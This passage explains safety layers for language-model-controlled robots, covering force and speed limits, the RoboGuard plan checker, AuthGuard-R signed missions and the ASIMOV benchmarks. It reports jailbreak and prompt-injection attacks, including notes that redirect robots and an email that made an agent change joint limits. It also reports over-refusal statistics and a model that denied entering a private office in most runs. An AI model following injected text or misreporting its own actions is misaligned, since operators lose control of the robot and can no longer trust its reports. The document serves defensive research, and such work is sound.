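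The standard relies on safety functions, which monitor the robot independently of the task program. A safety function might check the arm's speed against a limit, such as the 250 mm per second allowed while a person controls the robot manually during set-up. Others limit force. Under ISO/TS 15066, a robot may press on a trapped hand with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg, but on a face with only 65 newtons. If the robot exceeds a limit, the safety function triggers a protective stop, which brakes the motors and may cut their power. A person can also press an emergency stop button, and neither kind of stop goes through the planner.

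For robots that slow down or stop when somebody approaches, engineers calculate how much distance the robot must keep. In simplified form, it is

D = p·(r + s) + v·r + b + m

where p is the person's walking speed, v is the robot's speed towards the person, r is the time the system takes to react, s is the time the robot then takes to stop, b is its braking distance and m is a margin for measurement error. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves at 1.0. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a braking distance of 0.15 m and a margin of 0.2 m, D is 1.09 m. Every extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 m.

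A large model that takes a second to notice someone is therefore a poor replacement for a laser scanner. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. This is a useful extra precaution, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the same ability in version 1.5, warns that it is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Designers of a safety-rated system have shown that it very rarely fails dangerously, usually because duplicate components check each other.

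Limits of this kind work whether the planner misread an image, obeyed a sign or chose badly, provided the planner can't change them. Sun and Zhang used an email to get a coding agent to alter a joint's range, so a limit stored in a settings file that the agent can edit offers little protection. Direct control by a model also puts the equipment at risk. Li and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a frontier model moved a real robot's gripper directly, and the researchers halted the tests after unsafe actions damaged hardware.

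Like the joint limits in ROS, these limits don't account for purpose, so an arm could hand a toddler a knife slowly and gently without exceeding any of them. The force limits also protect people less when the robot is holding a knife, because a push that is harmless from a padded gripper can cause a serious wound from a blade. ISO 10218 addresses this by requiring an assessment of the whole application in advance, including the tools and objects the robot handles. That assessment is practical for a robot that sorts the same brackets all day, but much harder for one that might pick up anything in a kitchen.

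This layer leaves out many of the harms listed in *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Purdue University. Its 18 categories are drawn from ISO 10218, ISO/TS 15066, Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and accident reports. Six concern physical contact or movement, such as collisions, crushing and excessive force. The other twelve include theft, trespassing and secretly recording people, which a robot can do without moving fast or pressing hard.

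### RoboGuard: safety rules in temporal logic

A plan checker examines the planner's proposed steps before the robot carries them out. The check in Code as Policies was a very narrow one, since it blocked only certain Python features. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), checks the plan's physical consequences. It works as follows:

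1. A developer writes general safety rules in English, such as a rule against endangering people.
2. A second language model reads these rules together with a map of the robot's surroundings, which lists places, objects and the connections between them. It writes specific rules for that place in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.
3. Software checks whether the planner's steps would break any of these rules.
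4. If they would, the software searches for a plan that obeys all the rules and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original.

The second model doesn't receive the user's request, so a jailbreak in that request can't persuade it to relax the rules.

Suppose the map shows a knife in the kitchen and a child in the play area. The second model might write

G(carrying_knife → ¬in_play_area)

Here G means "at every step", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The rule therefore says that whenever the robot is carrying the knife, it must not be in the play area. An invented three-step plan would fail at its second step:

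| Step | Carrying the knife afterwards? | In the play area? | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the knife | Yes | No | Yes |
| Go to the play area | Yes | Yes | No |
| Put down the knife | No | Yes | Yes |

RoboGuard could correct this plan by leaving the robot in the kitchen. Each of the plan's three skills is harmless on its own, and SayCan's list would have allowed them all. Temporal logic applies to the sequence, so it can rule out a dangerous combination without banning knives or the play area.

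The rule depends on an accurate map, though. If the child has walked into the kitchen since the last update, the formula still protects an empty play area. The language model can also write the wrong formula, and the software will enforce it exactly. The robot could also be misled without breaking any rule. If a note on a box sends the robot to the storeroom, RoboGuard would not stop it, because taking a box to a storeroom is safe.

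Ravichandran and colleagues reported that, under jailbreak attacks, RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%, without making the robot worse at safe ones. Yeke and colleagues got much weaker results when they tested RoboGuard with a different planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, and 590 scenes. Each scene was a still image paired with a harmful command and a safe one. One harmful command was to smash a water bottle against the counter, and the matching safe one was to put it in a drawer.

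They also tested a Google safety prompt, which adds text to the model's instructions. The table combines their results for all 590 scenes. In the first four rows, lower numbers mean better protection, and the last row gives the share of safe commands that the system refused.

| | No protection | Google's safety prompt | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual deception succeeded | 75% | 72% | 75% |
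| RoboPAIR succeeded | 56% | 53% | 36% |
| Contextual jailbreak succeeded | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| Safety misalignment succeeded | 9% | 2% | 9% |
| Safe commands refused | 6% | 2% | 0% |

RoboGuard's developers designed it to resist RoboPAIR, the automated method behind the University of Pennsylvania's 2024 jailbreaks, and it helped a good deal against that method. It made no difference against conceptual deception, which describes a harmful act in terms that sound harmless. Yeke and colleagues found that RoboGuard sometimes dropped important words when it turned a request into a list of function calls. Without "boiling" or "violently", a dangerous request looks like an ordinary one about pouring water or putting something down.

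The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The original tests used a robot with rules and a map suited to its surroundings. Yeke and colleagues had to supply these inputs for hundreds of unrelated pictures, and their planner only had to answer "okay" or "deny". A plan checker probably works best in a place its developers have described carefully, such as one warehouse. There is less reason to expect it to work in a home it hasn't been set up for.

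RoboGuard's perfect record on safe commands also warrants some caution. A checker that runs after the planner shouldn't be able to turn the planner's refusals into acceptances, yet refusals fell from 6% without RoboGuard to zero with it. The protected and unprotected systems probably processed safe commands differently.

### AuthGuard-R: comparing each action with a signed mission

A note that sends a box to the wrong room causes no injury, but the robot has still done something nobody authorised. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) calls this "safety-compliant mission hijacking". Its main example is a hospital robot taking a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, the robot sees a notice saying that Station 101 is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The notice might be malicious, out of date or true. The robot can reach Station 103 without hitting anyone,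 so the trip would pass a safety check.

AuthGuard-R starts with a written mission. Software, possibly with help from a language model, turns the operator's request into a form that lists the robot, the permitted actions, the objects and places involved, numerical limits and an expiry time. The operator checks the form, and the software adds a digital signature that becomes invalid if anyone changes the form later. From then on, the planner can only propose actions. Software converts each proposal into a standard format and sends it through two gates:

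run the action = authorisation gate accepts AND safety gate accepts

The authorisation gate compares the proposal with the signed mission. The safety gate checks for physical danger and could be a system like RoboGuard. In the hospital, the authorisation gate rejects the trip to Station 103 because the signed destination is Station 101. The gate doesn't read the notice or the planner's reasons, so even a convincing notice can't affect its decision. The robot can then ask the operator, who can sign a new mission if the station really is closed.

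Chepuri and Srivastava first tested eleven unauthorised actions that they had designed to pass the safety gate. All eleven passed when the safety gate worked alone, but the two gates together blocked them all and still accepted all seven legitimate actions in the test. They then had two language models plan missions in which injected text was meant to change the task. The text came from a notice, a camera or a speech transcript. Its wording was fixed in some trials, and in others a second copy of the model rewrote it after seeing the planner's reply.

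| Planner | Injected text | Planner followed it | Gate then rejected the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The planners differed a great deal, and Haiku's overall rates don't show that it was especially vulnerable to one attack. When the injected text was fixed, Haiku swapped the signed object for another in all ten trials of that attack but followed only one of the other 50 injections. The gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions, whichever model had proposed them.

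This 100% is unsurprising, because an action counted as unauthorised if it departed from the signed mission, and the gate checks for those departures. Unless the software has bugs, it must catch them all. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that the software worked and that planners do produce such actions. It can't show how often a real mission form would leave out something important. That happened once during development, when the form allowed the robot to return to base but omitted the condition that its battery should be low. When an attack made the robot return to base, the gate allowed the action. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected it.

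The proposal also assumes that the standard format describes what the robot will physically do. In a design like Gemini Robotics, the software would have to convert a sentence for the VLA into an action, an object and a destination. Even if the conversion were correct, the gate would check only the order, not the movement the VLA produces from it.

The gates make the robot harder to use. Somebody has to check a form before each mission, and any legitimate change requires a new signature. Actions in restricted areas may also need a supervisor's approval. If the gate or its clock fails, the robot stops making progress, because the system rejects anything it can't verify. Chepuri and Srivastava give formulas for the added delay but no measurements, and they ran their tests without a robot or a simulator. They also tested only seven legitimate actions, too few to estimate reliably how often the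 gates wrongly reject one. Even if the true rate were 30%, all seven would go through about 8% of the time.

A bigger difficulty is that people often want robots for jobs they can't specify in advance, which makes AuthGuard-R better suited to deliveries than to housework. An operator can easily sign a form for one package and one destination. For "tidy the living room", the operator would have to list every object and where it may go, or sign a form so broad that someone could exploit it with a misleading note.

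Its log could be useful in both. The authorisation gate records every decision in a chain, so that a later change to one entry shows up in all the entries after it. The planner doesn't write these records, which matters because an owner who wants to find out where the robot went needs a source other than the planner. In simulations of everyday situations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

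### The planner's own judgement

Mission forms and logic rules cover only what somebody thought to write down. A good planner might also notice a danger that no one listed, such as a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a stove. Google DeepMind has developed a series of benchmarks, named ASIMOV after the science-fiction writer, to measure this kind of judgement.

The first ASIMOV benchmark appeared in March 2025. Google generated undesirable situations from photographs of real scenes and from hospital injury reports, then tested whether models could recognise them. It also gave the models a "constitution", a written set of rules for robot behaviour. With the best automatically written constitution, a model's answers agreed with people's judgements 84.3% of the time. A second version, later that year, included generated videos of safe scenes becoming dangerous.

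Videos can test whether a model identifies when to intervene as well as what the danger is. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, a child approaches an electrical outlet. Gemini Robotics 1.5 named electric shock as the risk and put the last moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds, after which even a correct warning would have been too late.

Recognising danger in a video is different from giving safe orders. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google introduced with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, tests a model as an orchestrator with a VLA among its tools. Parada says it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when unsure. Predicting whether a task is possible resembles what SayCan's value functions did.

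Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than ER 1.6 and other companies' leading models on two further safety tests, one on following physical safety constraints and one on detecting people nearby. Both tests are relevant to accidents, but neither covers deliberate attempts to mislead the robot.

Google addressed that in November 2026 with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source benchmark released alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5. It tests whether a model resists unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks, a tactic close to the conceptual deception that defeated RoboGuard. According to EconoTimes, Google reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for ER 2. If both models faced the same attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 18% to 0.5%.

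However, Google did not say that the 99.5% was a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, and it is not a score for Gemini Robotics 2.5. Argon is a general model that Google used as a simulation engine to speed up 2.5's development. A safe planner can refuse to pass on a harmful order, but the 99.5% does not measure what the VLA would do if such an order reached it.

Tests on real arms are also less encouraging than Google's figure. In September 2026, a group called Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a VLA named MolmoAct2 each controlled a pair of robot arms. The researchers asked directly for five hazardous tasks, without a jailbreak. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit safety refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*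 (Downing, 2026) lists stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals among the tasks. The 97% must come from a different count, because 22 refusals are 7% of the trials.

The tasks were repeated many times, so the results show consistent behaviour on five requests but don't give a general refusal rate. Even so, two of the strongest models available at the time rarely objected to clearly dangerous requests. Better models may not fix this by themselves. Li and colleagues describe a drone-control benchmark in which models that were excellent at writing code often did badly on safety.

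### Refusing safe requests

A robot could score perfectly on every test of harmful requests by refusing to do anything. Yeke and colleagues therefore also counted how often models refused the safe command for each scene. They first did this without any attacks or added protection:

| Model | Harmful commands accepted | Safe commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 11.6% | 2.4% |
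| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% | 5.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the fewest harmful commands but also refused more safe ones than any other model. At that rate, a robot that received 40 safe requests a day would refuse about two, and its owner might soon look for a way to turn the check off. But caution and usefulness don't have to conflict. GPT-5.4 Nano did better than ER 1.6 on both measures, even though Google trained ER 1.6 specifically for robots.

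Small differences in this table mean little, because the unprotected ER 1.6 refused 6% of safe commands in the later runs with attacks, more than twice its rate here.

The safe commands were also unusually easy to recognise because many of them mentioned safety, such as one to use minimal grip force when handing over an object. Real requests are less explicit. "Bring me the big knife" is normal from someone cooking dinner but alarming in the middle of an argument. Requests like this would probably lead to more wrongful refusals and more wrongful acceptances.

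*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) uses a more realistic design, letting twelve vision-language models and five VLAs act in simulated household scenes, some with a hazard and some without. It also separates refusals from failed attempts, so a robot that drops the kettle before it can pour boiling water on someone isn't credited with refusing. The VLMs can choose to refuse, but for the VLAs the benchmark has to count inaction as refusal. A VLA may have no way to refuse a bad order that the orchestrator passes on.

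### Text that may inform but not command

None of the planner's own judgements fully solves the problem of the note on the box, because taking the box to the storeroom is a reasonable thing to do. The robot has to treat the note differently from its owner's request. One approach is to mark each piece of text with its source and limit what text from that source can change. ASIDE does something similar inside the model, and AuthGuard-R does it outside, with rules such as these:

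| Source | What it may do | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Create or change a mission | Change the destination to Station 103 |
| Authorised supervisor | Approve an exceptional action | Allow entry to a locked ward |
| Trusted sensors | Update facts about the robot's state | Report that the robot is in the corridor |
| Text seen by the camera | Describe the surroundings | Report that a notice says Station 101 is closed |
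| Speech from people nearby | Provide information that the robot shouldn't simply trust | Report that a visitor mentioned a spill |
| The planner | Propose an action | Suggest asking the operator about the notice |

Chepuri and Srivastava apply these labels to individual details of a mission, which is stricter than labelling a whole prompt as trusted or untrusted. The operator's request can set the destination while the camera supplies the position of an obstacle.

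In the experiments, the test software attached the labels, so they always gave the right source. Labeling would be harder with a vision-language model that takes in a picture, a request and a web page together and then writes "take the box to the storeroom". That output has no label showing which input it came from, and asking the model would mean trusting the component that may have been misled. The comparison with the signed mission is therefore more dependable than the labels. It works even if nobody can trace the source, but only for details that the mission specifies.

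Robots still need to heed warning signs. Developers could allow this with a rule that observations may restrict what a robot does but never extend it. The robot would then avoid a corridor if a sign said it was closed, but it wouldn't open a locked ward, add a stop or change the recipient because of a sign. On reading the notice about Station 101, it would wait and ask.

This rule prevents most of the redirections in the experiments with signs and notes, but it leaves the robot open to false restrictions. A fake "no entry" sign could hold up deliveries all day. The rule also doesn't cover evacuation signs, which require a robot to move.

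The hardest case is a bystander who shouts "stop". Under the rules in the table, speech from people nearby has no authority, so a robot that followed them literally would keep moving even if someone's sleeve were caught in its gripper. Steinberg and Gal found the same conflict when they told language models to distrust what they heard. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest approving in advance a small set of emergency actions that would not need a new signature, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help.

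Anyone could then stop the robot, including someone who only wanted to be a nuisance. AuthGuard-R lists false warnings among the attacks of concern, but its tests with language models didn't include any. For most robots, accepting some false stops seems right, because a false stop might delay a package by ten minutes, while ignoring a real warning could lead to someone losing a finger. Delays matter more for a robot carrying urgent medicine, and stopping isn't always safe. A humanoid that loses power in mid-step falls over, and a wheeled robot could stop in front of a fire exit.

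Restarting calls for more caution than stopping. A robot that stopped because a person came too close can use its sensors to confirm that the person has left. But if it stopped because someone shouted, that person may have seen something the robot's cameras can't see, so a clear camera image isn't enough reason to continue. An operator should decide whether to restart it, and would then also find out if someone was stopping the robot repeatedly.

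A shouted "stop" shouldn't wait for the planner, either. Speech recognition and a language model both add delay, and at the speeds in the earlier example, every second adds 2.6 m to the distance the robot needs. A simple detector for the word "stop", connected directly to the robot's safety controller, could react much faster. It would sometimes stop the robot by mistake, but it couldn't be used to send the robot somewhere else.
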